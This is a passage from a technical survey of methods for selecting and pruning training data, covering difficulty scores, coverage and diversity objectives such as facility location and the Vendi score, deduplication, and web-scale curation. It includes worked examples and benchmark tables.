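| Removing the hardest only | 88.46 | 80.98 | 80.62 |
| Both (CCS) | 95.04 | **90.93** | **85.70** |

At a pruning rate of 90%, removing the hardest images helped more than sampling in bands, but combining them worked much better than either alone. The best value of β rose with the pruning rate, from zero at 50% to 30% of the dataset at 90%. Zheng and colleagues found these values by grid search, which adds computation and gives CCS an advantage over random selection, which has nothing to tune. However, they searched only in steps of ten percentage points, and the gain over random selection is several times the spread between runs.

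The CCS subset was 6.7 points more accurate than the random subset, but their mean distances were almost the same (0.592 and 0.589), so better coverage does not explain the gain. CCS avoids the loss of coverage that difficulty ranking causes, and its lead over random selection probably comes from including a larger share of moderately hard images than the pool has. When Zheng's team instead sampled images with a probability that rose with difficulty, accuracy at 90% pruning was 77.66%, much better than strict ranking by the same score but still below random selection.

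### Difficulty and diversity on a graph

CCS spreads its budget across levels of difficulty, but it doesn't check whether two images in the same band are near-copies. Maharana, Yadav and Bansal (2023), in *D2 Pruning*, take the positions of the examples into account as well. Their method builds a graph that links each example to its nearest neighbours, with a weight e that falls with distance:

e(i, j) = exp(−γ d(i, j)²).

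Each example starts with its difficulty score x. The method then adds its neighbours' scores, scaled by the weights:

x(i) ← x(i) + Σⱼ e(i, j) x(j).

Next, it repeatedly selects the example with the highest total and lowers the totals of that example's neighbours:

x(j) ← x(j) − e(k, j) x(k), where k is the example just selected.

Suppose a pool contains two nearly identical hard images with scores of 5 and a link of weight 0.9, and four similar easy images with scores of 2 and links of weight 0.8. Links between the two groups are negligible. After the first update, each hard image has a total of 5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9.5, and each easy one has 2 + 3 × 0.8 × 2 = 6.8. The method selects a hard image, and the other hard image's total drops to 0.95. It then selects an easy image, and the totals of the other three drop to 1.36. Ranking by difficulty would have selected both hard images, but this method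 selects an easy image second because its total includes the weighted scores of three similar images.

Maharana's team compared D2 pruning with CCS on the same datasets.

| Selection method | CIFAR-100, 50% pruned | CIFAR-100, 80% | CIFAR-100, 90% | ImageNet, 50% pruned | ImageNet, 80% | ImageNet, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 71.1 | 57.4 | 44.8 | 70.3 | 62.5 | 52.3 |
| CCS | 74.4 | 64.0 | **57.3** | 70.5 | 64.5 | **57.3** |
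| D2 pruning | **75.9** | **65.2** | 56.9 | **71.8** | **65.9** | 55.6 |

D2 pruning beat CCS at pruning rates up to 80%, usually by one or two points, but CCS was ahead at 90%. On CIFAR-10 the two were within half a point at every rate. Some of D2's lead may come from tuning, because Maharana and colleagues searched over two settings on the CIFAR datasets and reported the best of three configurations on ImageNet.

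The study also tested selection without the difficulty scores. Greedy selection for the smallest covering radius gave a spread-out set with too many easy images. The graph method with equal starting scores gave a set much like a random sample, and a version that used no labels did worse than random selection on ImageNet. Coverage alone was not enough to beat random selection in these tests, and the improvement came from combining it with some preference for hard examples.

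### Why a cutoff loses part of the data

CCS and D2 pruning are empirical fixes. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (Ayed and Hayou, 2023) concludes that a better difficulty score mostly wouldn't solve the problem. It studies rules that score each example separately and keep the fraction r with the best scores. As the pool grows, the distribution of the kept data approaches the pool distribution restricted to the region where scores pass the cutoff. Inside that region, the density is 1/r times the pool's density. Everything outside it is missing, however much data the developer collects.

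Every such rule therefore ends up equally far from the pool, as measured by KL(selected || pool). This divergence is ln(1/r), where r is the fraction of the pool that the developer keeps, or 2.3 nats when r is 10%. KL(pool || selected) is infinite. For random selection, both divergences approach zero as the sample grows.

A distorted training set does not always produce a worse model. If a straight line separates two classes perfectly, for example, the examples near the line are enough to find it. Ayed and Hayou therefore prove separate results about the trained model. For two-class problems and scores that depend on the labels, they show that when the fraction of examples kept is small enough, a sufficiently large model does worse than one trained on randomly selected examples, even with unlimited data. For models of any size, they show under mild conditions that each score has some data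 distribution on which it fails in this way.

Their simulation shows how the failure happens. They drew labels at random, with a different label more likely on each side of a boundary, and kept the examples with the largest errors. Far from the boundary, the hardest examples are those that got the unlikely label. When the rule kept 20% of the data, the labels it kept in these regions were the opposite of the usual ones, so a model trained on this set would learn the wrong rule there. Something similar may explain why the difficulty scores did so badly on CIFAR-10 even when their subsets lay close to the test data.

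Ayed and Hayou propose filling part of the selected set with a random sample of the rejected examples and giving those examples more weight in the loss. If a developer keeps 1,000 examples from 10,000, choosing 900 by score and 100 at random from the other 9,100, each random example must count 91 times to represent the rejected ones. This corrects the average loss, but the 100 heavily weighted examples dominate it, and the effective sample size is only about 121. In the simulation, the correction beat random selection at moderate pruning rates, reaching the same error with a third to a half of the data, but did worse than random selection when the developer kept only 10%. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the corrected methods beat random selection for some splits between scored and random examples, though not always by a significant margin.

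Ayed and Hayou acknowledge that their theorems have limits. The theorems describe what happens as the pool grows without bound while the model stays the same size, and the models they apply to could be unrealistically large. They don't cover D2 pruning, in which an example's score depends on what the method has already selected. The main point still applies in part to CCS, because its cutoff for the hardest examples also removes a region completely. Removing those examples is probably worthwhile on CIFAR-10, where many of them are odd or mislabelled, but it could be harmful if they were a rare group that the model needed to handle.

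### Fine-tuning language models

In the fine-tuning study described earlier, Pandia and colleagues tested whether difficulty scores work for language models, which produce text instead of choosing from a fixed list of classes. They used Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B, two open models with about 8 and 7 billion parameters, and three sets of multiple-choice questions about common sense and everyday situations. The five difficulty scores were:

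- perplexity, where high means hard;
- confidence, the average probability of the correct answer during training, where low means hard;
- variability, how much that probability changes between epochs;
- variance of gradients, how much the model's sensitivity to the input changes during training;
- usable information, how much the question helps the model predict the answer, where low means hard.

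Pandia's team kept between 1% and 75% of each dataset. Random selection was competitive with all five difficulty scores and often did best. Among the scores, variability did best on one dataset and variance of gradients on the other two. Most methods came close to the accuracy of training on the full dataset once they kept half of it.

They then compared accuracy with the Jensen–Shannon divergence between each subset and the full data. For the six pairs of model and dataset, the rank correlation ranged from −0.71 to −0.90, so subsets closer to the full data generally gave better models. However, each correlation combines subsets of different sizes. A larger subset is almost certain to be closer to the full data, and it also gives the model more to learn from, so some of the correlation would appear even if coverage had no effect of its own. Comparing methods at the same subset size would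 be a better test. Pandia and colleagues leave the question of cause to future work.

The paper's own selection method groups the data into as many clusters as there are examples to keep, then picks one example at random from each. It did about as well as random selection on the three question sets. Choosing the example with the highest perplexity in each cluster did not help, and it hurt accuracy when the subset was small. D2 pruning did badly on two of the three question sets with small subsets, and sometimes the fine-tuned model was worse than the original.

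The cluster method did better on the Tülu 3 mixture, which Pandia's team cut to 50,000 examples. They fine-tuned only OLMo 2 and tested it on exam questions (MMLU), hard reasoning problems (BBH) and Python coding problems (HumanEval).

| Selection method | MMLU, 5% kept | MMLU, 25% kept | BBH, 5% | BBH, 25% | HumanEval, 5% | HumanEval, 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of gradients | 59.6 | 61.2 | 46.8 | 48.3 | 33.6 | 32.3 |
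| Variability | 61.8 | 61.9 | **49.7** | 47.9 | 31.5 | 30.6 |
| Random selection | 61.2 | 61.7 | 48.8 | 48.2 | **36.5** | 37.5 |
| One per cluster | **62.6** | **62.6** | 48.8 | **48.4** | 31.8 | **40.2** |
| All the data | 62.2 | 62.2 | 48.5 | 48.5 | 45.9 | 45.9 |

Across all five subset sizes and three tests, the cluster method scored highest in ten of 15 comparisons. On average, it beat random selection by only 0.9 points on MMLU, 0.4 on BBH and 0.9 on HumanEval. HumanEval scores are also noisy. Random selection scored 36.5 with 5% of the data, 31.1 with 10% and 36.4 with 15%. The evidence against strict difficulty ranking is stronger. With 1% of the data, random selection scored 47.4 on BBH, while ranking by variability scored 7.5 and ranking by perplexity scored 11.5.

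Another reason to prefer coverage for fine-tuning is that it takes less compute. Every difficulty score except perplexity requires first fine-tuning the model on the full dataset, and usable information requires doing so twice. A developer who needs only one model would save no compute by pruning afterwards. The cluster method needs only one pass through the data to compute embeddings.

In all of these experiments except Tülu 3, the test data came from the same source as the pool, so covering varied data and matching the target were nearly the same task, and a random sample did both fairly well. The two tasks are similar only when the pool has roughly the same mix as the target. Pandia's divergence measures how well a selected set matches the pool, whatever the target is. In the three-topic pool, a random sample would do well on that measure and still be far from a target that is half encyclopaedia.

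## Selection rules that reward variety directly

A random sample keeps the pool's variety but doesn't add to it. To add variety, a method has to score whole sets. Axelrod's method and GIO score whole sets, but only by closeness to a target sample. Other methods include variety in the objective, and most balance it against quality or closeness to a target.

### Facility location

The best-known objective of this kind is facility location, named after the problem of placing warehouses so that every customer has one nearby. For a pool V and a selected set S, the score is

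F(S) = Σᵥ max( sim(s, v) over s in S ), summed over every item v in V,

where sim is usually the cosine similarity of two embeddings. Each pool item contributes its similarity to the nearest selected item, so the score is high when every part of the pool has a close representative. It therefore measures coverage of the pool, much as Zheng's mean distance does, whereas the covering radius depends only on the worst-represented item.

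Suppose a pool contains three forum posts about one problem, two news stories about one event and a page of garbled text.

| Similarity | Post 1 | Post 2 | Post 3 | Story 1 | Story 2 | Garbled page |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Post 2 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Post 3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Story 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.7 | 0 |
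| Story 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Garbled page | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Finding the best set exactly is too slow for large pools, so developers use a greedy algorithm. It starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the item that raises the score most. The next table gives the gain from adding each item at each step.

| Item | First step | Second step | Third step |
|---|---|---|---|
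| Post 1 | 3.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Post 2 | **3.2** | selected | selected |
| Post 3 | 3.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Story 1 | 2.3 | **1.3** | selected |
| Story 2 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| Garbled page | 1.0 | 1.0 | **1.0** |

The algorithm picks Post 2 first because it is closest to the other posts. Post 1 and Post 3 then have a close representative, so their gains fall from 3.1 to 0.1. The two stories tie, and the algorithm takes Story 1. It picks the garbled page third because nothing in the set resembles it. These three items score 5.5, while a top-k ranking by the first column would pick the three posts and score 3.4.

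An item's gain never rises as the set grows. Functions with this property of diminishing returns are called submodular. Formally, if A is contained in B and j is outside B, then

F(A + j) − F(A) ≥ F(B + j) − F(B).

*Lazy and Fast Greedy MAP Inference for Determinantal Point Process* (2022) gives conditions under which the greedy algorithm's set scores at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible score. The set has a fixed maximum size, and the score is submodular, never falls when an item is added, and is not negative for the empty set.

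The guarantee for greedy selection follows from diminishing returns. Suppose the best set of k items scores higher than the current set by some gap. Adding all k of those items would close the gap, so their separate gains must add up to at least the whole gap. At least one of them must therefore close at least 1/k of it, and the greedy choice does at least as well. After k steps, at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the original gap remains, which is always less than 1/e. The guarantee covers only the score, and a set with a high score can still train a poor model.

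Diminishing returns also reduce computation. An item's old gain is an upper limit on its current one, so the algorithm can skip any item whose old gain is below the best current gain it has found in that step. In the second step above, it would not need to recompute the garbled page's gain.

### Determinants and the Vendi score

Determinants and the Vendi score measure variety without a pool. They use only the similarities among the selected items.

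Treat each item as an arrow of length one and let the similarity of two items be the inner product of their arrows. The determinant of the similarity table is then the squared volume of the solid that the arrows span. For two items with similarity s, it is 1 − s². Arrows pointing in nearly the same direction span almost no volume. *Learning Determinantal Point Processes* (2012) describes a way to draw random sets with probability proportional to this squared volume. It also gives each item a quality q, which lengthens its arrow, so the log probability of a set S is, up to a constant,

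2 Σ ln q(i) + ln det(K_S),

where K_S is the table of similarities within S. The first term rises with quality and the second with diversity.

The Vendi score, an effective count of distinct items, depends on the eigenvalues λ of K_S divided by the number of items:

Vendi(S) = exp( −Σ λ ln λ ).

For two items, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. The three measures disagree about the best pair in the example.

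| Selected pair | Facility location | Determinant | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post 2 and Story 1 | **4.5** | 0.96 | 1.96 |
| Post 2 and garbled page | 4.2 | **1.00** | **2.00** |
| Post 1 and Post 2 | 3.3 | 0.19 | 1.22 |

Facility location favours the story because that story also represents the other one. The determinant and the Vendi score favour the garbled page because it is slightly less like Post 2. Neither measure accounts for the fact that the page represents nothing else in the pool.

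The determinant, facility location and the Vendi score also treat copies differently. Friedman and Dieng (2022) point out in *The Vendi Score* that a single duplicate makes the determinant zero, however varied the other items are. With facility location, a copy adds nothing to the score but takes up a place in the set. With the Vendi score, a copy makes the set less balanced. Adding a second copy of Post 2 to the first pair lowers the score from 1.96 to 1.86, and a set with 90 copies of one document and 10 of a completely different one scores only 1.38. The Vendi score therefore measures both how many kinds of item a set contains and how evenly it is spread over them.

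The 63% guarantee for greedy selection does not carry over easily to determinants. *Submodularity In Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) notes that the log determinant is submodular but can fall when items join the set. With vectors of length one, it never rises. Even where a guarantee holds for the logarithm, the determinant can be far below the best one. If the best log determinant is 10 and the greedy set reaches 6.3, the greedy set's determinant is only about 2.5% of the best.

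The determinant also can't compare sets that have more items than the space has dimensions. In a space with 384 dimensions, any 385 arrows span zero volume. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024) avoided this limit in *Diversity Measurement and Subset Selection for Instruction Tuning Datasets* by using a similarity that decays with distance, exp(−γ‖x − y‖²), which gives larger sets of distinct items a nonzero determinant. They selected instruction data greedily with a weighted sum of log quality and log determinant.

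### A weight between quality and variety

Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Data Diversity Matters for Robust Instruction Tuning*, combined quality with facility location. Their method, quality-diversity instruction tuning (QDIT), builds a set greedily and at each step adds the item a with the highest

(1 − w) × [ F(S + a) − F(S) ] + w × q(a).

A weight w of 1 gives a plain quality ranking, and a weight of 0 gives facility location. The similarities compare only the instructions, not the answers. For most datasets, the quality score q came from a reward model, which predicts how much people would like an answer. For Alpaca, it came from ChatGPT.

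At least in the formula as written, quality matters more in later picks, because facility-location gains shrink as the set grows while each item's quality stays the same. The gains are also sums over the whole pool, so a weight of 0.7 balances the two terms differently for 15,000 candidates than for 1.3 million.

Bukharin's team selected between 1,000 and 10,000 examples from each of five datasets, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on each selection and scored its answers with a reward model. They measured worst-case performance by averaging each model's scores on the 10% of test instructions where it did worst. The table covers three of the datasets.

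| Dataset | Average: random | Average: quality only | Average: QDIT | Worst 10%: random | Worst 10%: quality only | Worst 10%: QDIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraChat, 10,000 of 1.3 million | 6.22 | 6.96 | **6.99** | 2.62 | 3.41 | **3.50** |
| Mixed, 10,000 of 270,000 | 5.44 | 6.14 | **6.28** | 2.26 | 2.97 | **3.05** |
| Alpaca, 3,000 of 52,000 | 5.49 | 5.63 | **5.66** | 2.11 | 2.31 | **2.51** |

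Over all five datasets, QDIT raised average scores by 1.5% and worst-case scores by 5.2% compared with quality-only selection, with little change on the instructions that models already handled best. When Bukharin and colleagues varied w, the weight on quality, average and worst-case scores were usually highest at 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. Performance dropped significantly at 0.1, where variety dominated, and also dropped at 1, where only quality counted.

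The size of the gain from selecting for quality is uncertain because the reward model that graded the answers also seems to have been used to select the data for four of the five datasets. On those four, quality-only selection beat random selection by 0.7 to 0.9 points, compared with 0.14 on Alpaca, the fifth. Using the same model for selection and grading affects the comparison between quality-only selection and QDIT less, since both used the same scores. When another language model, Claude 2, judged the answers to the hardest 10% of prompts, QDIT beat quality-only selection on four of the five datasets.

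Variety may improve worst-case performance by making it more likely that the training set contains something close to an unexpected request. The QDIT set contained the closest training example for more test instructions than the quality-only set did. For a test instruction that asked for help making a short video, the QDIT set included a request for a short video on nutrition, while the nearest example in the quality-only set was unrelated. If this explanation is right, variety helps by covering a target distribution that nobody has specified.

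### Variety around a target sample

When the developer does have a target sample, the method can look for variety near it. *TSDS* (short for task-specific data selection), by Liu, Karbasi and Rekatsinas (2024), states the trade-off between matching and variety in one formula. Suppose there are M target examples and N candidates. Each target example has 1/M of the total probability to distribute among the candidates. Let γ(i, j) be the amount that target example i gives to candidate j, and let d(i, j) be the distance between them. TSDS chooses γ to minimise

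(α / C) Σ γ(i, j) d(i, j) + (1 − α) G(γ).

The first term is an optimal transport cost, the total distance that the probability travels, and it is small when the chosen candidates lie close to the target examples. C is a constant that puts the two terms on a similar scale. The second term is the diversity penalty,

G(γ) = M × the largest gap between any γ(i, j) and 1/(MN).

Every γ(i, j) would equal 1/(MN) if each target example spread its probability evenly over the whole pool, so the penalty is large when a target example puts much of its probability on a few candidates.

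TSDS divides each target example's probability equally among its K nearest candidates, then draws training examples at random with the resulting probabilities. The parameter α determines K. At α = 1, only the nearest candidate receives any probability, and at α = 0 the method becomes random selection. In one test, K was about 960 at α = 0.2 and 76 at α = 0.8.

If 100 of a target example's nearest candidates are copies of one document, that document gets 100 shares. TSDS corrects for this by estimating a density ρ for each candidate and making the candidate's share proportional to 1/ρ. It estimates the density by counting the candidate's neighbours within a chosen distance, giving closer ones more weight. Three exact copies with no other neighbours each have a density of 3, so together they count as one document. If three of a target example's five neighbours form a loose cluster with a density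 of 1.5 each, and the other two have a density of 1, the cluster's combined share falls from 60% to 50%.

Liu and colleagues compared TSDS with LESS using the same gradient features, the same three tests and a pool of 270,000 instructions. With each method, they fine-tuned the open models Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B on 1% of the pool per epoch. The scores below are averages of three runs.

| Training data | Llama 2: multilingual questions | Llama 2: exam questions | Llama 2: puzzles | Mistral: multilingual questions | Mistral: exam questions | Mistral: puzzles |
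|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 40.6 | 45.7 | 39.1 | 49.6 | **62.4** | **56.5** |
| Whole pool | 52.7 | **51.4** | 41.4 | 44.7 | 58.9 | 48.0 |
| Random 1% | 47.8 | 45.9 | 38.2 | 57.8 | 59.4 | 53.7 |
| LESS, 1% | 54.0 | 48.3 | 40.2 | 59.0 | 61.1 | 53.7 |
| TSDS, 1% | **55.4** | 47.9 | **42.0** | **63.6** | 60.5 | 56.3 |

TSDS beat random selection in all six comparisons, the whole pool in five and LESS in four. Its average lead over LESS was 1.6 points. Mistral did better on exam questions and puzzles with no fine-tuning, so its results are less impressive than they look. TSDS also draws a new sample for each of the four epochs, so its models saw more distinct examples than those trained with LESS. To check whether this explained the lead, Liu's team gave LESS 4% of the pool for a single epoch, and TSDS still won five of the six comparisons. It is unclear how much of the gain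 comes from variety, because TSDS also gives every target example an equal share of the probability, which LESS does not, and this test did not separate the two effects.

Another test, classifying text from three domains, gives better evidence for the trade-off. Scores were steady for α between 0.2 and 0.8 and dropped at both ends. On the biomedical dataset, the F1 score was 76.7 at α = 0.6 but only 67.7 at α = 1, where the method used only the nearest neighbour of each target example. To test the duplicate correction, Liu and colleagues copied a random 1% of the pool 1,000 times each, so copies made up about 90% of it. DSIR and uncorrected TSDS lost more than two points on average, while the scores of corrected TSDS stayed steady. With milder duplication, at most a tenth of the pool, all the methods did about as well as before.

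### Matching the pool and filtering for quality

*Rethinking Data Selection as Distribution Matching on Semantic Manifolds* (2026) uses the whole pool as its target. It reports that embeddings of instruction data lie near a few low-dimensional surfaces, called manifolds, instead of filling the space. Its method, QMAC, is designed to remove poor examples while preserving the pool's distribution along these surfaces.

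QMAC compares the selected set with the pool using the characteristic function of each, φ(t) = average of exp(i⟨t, x⟩) over the embeddings x in the set. Two distributions are identical if their characteristic functions agree at every t. QMAC picks random values of t in five bands and averages the squared difference between the two functions. Small values of t (low frequencies) compare the broad shape of the distributions, and large values compare fine detail. In a test with 9,000 clean and 1,000 corrupted examples, the low bands responded mainly to missing task types and the high bands to noise.

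A random sample matches the pool on average, so QMAC measures a candidate set's mismatch with the pool relative to that of random samples of the same size. It also compares the set's quality, as scored by small language models, with that of random samples of that size. It then searches for the set with the best weighted sum of the two measures.

The main experiment used Vision-Flan, a dataset of images with instructions, and compared QMAC with random selection and nine other methods, including D2 pruning. With QMAC, a 7-billion-parameter model reached 104.0% of the performance from training on all the data when it used 10% of the data, and 106.0% when it used 15%. Both results were better than those of every other selection method. On three other datasets, the only baselines were random selection and the full data. QMAC beat random selection in all 18 combinations of dataset, model and budget,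 and it beat the full data in half of them.

On Vision-Flan, quality scores alone did better than matching alone with 5% of the data, but matching did better with 10% and 15%. Combining them was best at every size. Random selection therefore leaves room for improvement even when the pool is the right target, but some of the gain may come from departing from the pool's distribution. In a two-dimensional plot of the embeddings, the QMAC selection looked more evenly spread than a random sample and lacked much of the sparse ring at the edge of the data.

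### Noise and outliers

The main objection to selecting for diversity is that unusual data is often bad. In the six-item example, the determinant and the Vendi score were higher with the garbled page than with a news story. Greedy selection for the smallest covering radius has the same weakness, because it always picks the point farthest from those already selected. Friedman and Dieng say developers should use the Vendi score alongside a measure of quality.

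Facility location partly protects against selecting outliers, because an isolated page represents only itself and can never add more than 1 to the objective. A post that raises 100 other posts' similarity to their closest selected item from 0.90 to 0.95 adds 5, so it is selected before the isolated page. But the gains in crowded regions shrink as the set grows, while the outliers' gains do not, so a large enough budget will include the outliers. In the small example, the garbled page was the third item selected.

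Moser, Nauen and colleagues (2025), in *SubZeroCore*, reduced the gains of outliers by multiplying each candidate's similarities by a density weight,

weight = exp( −(r − μ)² / (2σ²) ),

where r is the distance from the candidate to its K-th nearest neighbour, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of r over the data. The weight is highest in regions of average density and lower both for isolated items and for items in very crowded regions. An item two standard deviations from the mean gets a weight of 0.14. If the garbled page had this weight and the other items had weights near 1, its gain would fall to 0.14, and Story 2 would take third place with 0.3.

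They compared SubZeroCore with other methods on ImageNet, training three networks on each selected set.

| Selection method | Needs a trained model first | 80% pruned | 90% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most forgotten | yes | 60.36 | **55.31** |
| SubZeroCore | no | **60.78** | 54.01 |
| Facility location | no | 60.06 | 52.49 |
| Smallest covering radius | no | 59.06 | 48.11 |
| All the data | no | 69.52 | 69.52 |

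The weight added 1.5 points to facility location at a 90% pruning rate and 0.7 at 80%. Selecting for the smallest covering radius was much worse at 90%, as expected from the objection, but it reached 66.04 at a 50% pruning rate, a point above selecting by forgetting score. Half the data has room for both the outliers and plenty of ordinary images. The comparison has no random baseline, so it does not show whether any of these methods was worth using on ImageNet.

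The weight also helped with wrong labels. When Moser's team mislabelled 10% of the CIFAR-10 images, SubZeroCore lost less accuracy than plain facility location. Selection took about a minute because the method trains no model beforehand.

A document in a rare dialect can be as far from its neighbours as a page of garbled text, so distance alone isn't enough to distinguish them. Density weights and quality scores are the two main responses to this problem, but both can undervalue the dialect. A density weight lowers the value of both documents, and a quality score separates them only if the scoring model rates the dialect as good text. TSDS avoids most of the problem by looking for variety only near the target examples. It would be unlikely to select the garbled page, but it would also be unlikely to select the dialect if the target sample contained no examples of it.

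### Dependence on the embedding

Every method above also depends on how it represents the data, because the representation determines which items count as similar. When Wang and colleagues first represented examples by their gradients, selecting for variety favoured short answers and examples with unusually large gradients. Rescaling the gradients to the same magnitude made them useful, particularly for pools that were not very diverse.

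Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 diversity measures on sets of 10,000 items. They built sequences of sets in which only one property increased: the number of categories, how evenly the items were spread over them, or how different the categories were. They then used rank correlation to check whether each measure ordered the sets correctly. For difference between categories, the log determinant had a correlation of 1.00 on simulated points but only 0.24 on sentences from Wikipedia. The best measure on Wikipedia text, an entropy computed on a graph of the items, averaged 0.88 over the three properties, compared with 0.77 for the Vendi score. The average correlation for mean pairwise distance, the most common measure, was about half as high on real data as on simulated data, and Su and colleagues advise against using it.

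Some of these results depended on the embedding model. With a model designed to capture writing style, the measures could not detect variety in topics. Two other models designed to capture meaning gave mostly the same results as the original model, but the mean pairwise distance detected evenness poorly with the original and well with one of the others. QMAC beat random selection with embedding models of three different sizes, but all three belonged to the same family and may share the same weaknesses.

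A developer can test an embedding before relying on it by building a few sets whose variety is known, such as one with ten topics and one with fifty, and checking that the diversity score ranks them correctly. This test takes much less compute than a training run, but only training can show whether the kind of variety the embedding detects will improve the model.

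## Evidence from curating web-scale data

The direct tests of variety described so far mostly used images or instruction data, from pools of at most a few million items. Pretraining pools are hundreds of times larger and contain far more repetition and junk. Since 2023, several teams have tested variety at that scale, at first by removing redundant data and later by combining variety with quality scores.

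### Removing near-copies

Exact matching misses many of the copies on the web, such as a photograph with a different crop or an advertisement with only the town's name changed. Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues (2023), in *SemDeDup*, removed such items, which they call semantic duplicates, in four steps:

1. Convert every item into an embedding with an existing model.
2. Group the embeddings into clusters.
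3. Within each cluster, compare all pairs and treat two items as duplicates if their cosine similarity is at least 1 − ε.
4. From each group of duplicates, keep the item least similar to the cluster's centre.

Clustering makes the method practical. The main pool was LAION-440M, which has 440 million captioned web images, and comparing every pair would take about 1.9 × 10¹⁷ comparisons. Comparing images only within 50,000 clusters of roughly equal size takes a few trillion.

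With ε set to 0.03, half of the images in the pool had at least one duplicate. One cluster contained about 307,000 copies of the European Union flag, and another about 318,000 copies of an "Image not found" icon. A model that passes over the data 32 times, as the one in this study did, would train on the flag almost ten million times.

Abbas and colleagues trained CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions, and tested how well they classified images without further training.

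| Images kept | Training steps, relative to full data | ImageNet | Average of 24 datasets | Average of six harder test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 68.74 | 54.12 | 55.94 |
| 50% | 50% | 68.27 | 54.59 | 55.87 |
| 50% | 75% | **69.21** | **55.07** | **56.36** |

After duplicates were removed, training on half the data for half as many steps gave almost the same accuracy as training on the full pool, and some extra training on the smaller set gave better accuracy. Finding the duplicates added about 1% to the computation.

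The gain was smaller on text. For C4, a filtered version of Common Crawl, models trained for longer on deduplicated data matched the perplexity of models trained on the full dataset with 10–15% less compute. C4's developers had already removed repeated three-sentence passages, so fewer duplicates remained.

This kind of deduplication has since become common. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025), a report on video models, describes the same method with 10,000 clusters, which removed about 30% of the training video.

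### Thinning typical documents

Some redundancy consists of documents that are merely typical. Tirumala, Simig and colleagues (2023), in *D4*, began with Common Crawl text after MinHash, a standard method that finds documents with many word sequences in common. They still found dense clusters of near-identical pages, including shoe advertisements generated from one template. D4 deals with these clusters and then thins the rest:

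1. Apply SemDeDup and keep 75% of the documents.
2. Cluster the remaining documents again.
3. Discard the documents nearest to their cluster centres until the set is small enough.

The earlier steps leave 75% of the pool, so the last step keeps one in three of the remaining documents to end with a quarter of the pool. The second clustering matters because many copies of a document pull a cluster centre towards them. Models trained without the second clustering did significantly worse.

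A model with 6.7 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens selected from about 400 billion, needed about 20% fewer training steps to reach the perplexity of a model trained on randomly selected data. Its average accuracy on 16 language tasks was about 2% higher. The shorter training saved roughly 4,300 GPU-hours, but computing the embeddings used 888.

Training twice on data selected by D4 could also work better than training once on random data. For a 1.3-billion-parameter model with a training budget of 40 billion tokens, two passes over 20 billion tokens selected by D4 gave a perplexity of 13.85 on a set of instructions and answers. One pass over 40 billion random tokens gave 14.19, and two passes over 20 billion random tokens gave 14.37.

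But D4 always worsened perplexity on ordinary web text, including text held out from the pool itself. Tirumala and colleagues traced the loss to easy documents near the cluster centres, which D4 thins out. Matching conflicts with variety here because a random sample matches the web best, so models trained on it are best at predicting more web text, while models trained on the thinned set do better on tasks that look less like the average page. In the paper's tests, models with better task accuracy had slightly worse web perplexity, which suggests that the pool was the wrong target.

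### When the highest scores go to similar documents

Deduplication doesn't distinguish good text from bad, so developers usually combine it with a quality filter. A strict filter can reduce variety. *Learning from the Best, Differently* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) scored documents in Nemotron-CC, the collection of filtered and rephrased web pages used in the BETR tests. It then trained models of 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. Training on the 100 billion highest-scoring tokens gave the worst model. Training on the same number of tokens sampled from a larger set of high-scoring documents gave a better one.

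He et al. attribute this to similarity among the top documents, whose embeddings lay closer together. Their evidence is rather weak because they used 1,000 texts and measured distances in a two-dimensional projection. The benchmark results below are better evidence.

Orthogonal Diversity-Aware Selection (ODiS) starts with a language model giving each document 11 scores for traits such as coherence, depth, difficulty and accuracy. Some of these scores are correlated, so ODiS uses principal component analysis (PCA) to replace the scores with uncorrelated weighted sums of them.

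For example, suppose depth and difficulty each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. PCA replaces them with

(depth + difficulty) / √2, with variance 1.8, and (depth − difficulty) / √2, with variance 0.2.

Documents that rank highest on the sum of depth and difficulty are both deep and difficult. Those that rank highest on the difference are deep for their difficulty, such as clear explanations of advanced ideas. PCA could equally well return the difference with its sign reversed, which would rank difficult but shallow text highest. The later components therefore describe kinds of document more than levels of quality.

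ODiS trains a small model to predict each component. For each of the first four components, it fills a quarter of the budget with the top documents. Fewer than 2% of the selected documents overlapped between components.

| Selection from Nemotron-CC | HellaSwag (everyday scenes) | ARC-Challenge (science) | Average of five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 58.3 | 35.0 | 63.2 |
| Top documents on the first component | 43.1 | 36.4 | 57.1 |
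| Top documents on the average of four components | 53.3 | 35.3 | 60.0 |
| Random sample of a larger top group, same average | **58.9** | 39.2 | 62.3 |
| ODiS | 58.4 | **41.6** | **66.3** |

The averages here were calculated from the five task scores. Three of them differ from the published averages, including the one for ODiS, which He and colleagues report as 66.0. In a separate table, the same four-component selection averages 65.6, so the gain over random selection is about 2.4 to 3.1 points.

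The first component mainly reflects knowledge and difficulty. Selecting on it alone slightly improved science accuracy but lowered HellaSwag accuracy by 15 points, probably because the model was trained on too little text about everyday life. Adding the second, third and fourth components in turn raised the average to 61.7, 62.6 and 65.6. This fits the explanation that the data lacked variety, but correlation among the scores may be only part of the cause, since most pairs of the original scores correlated below 0.5.

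### Setting proportions and quality together

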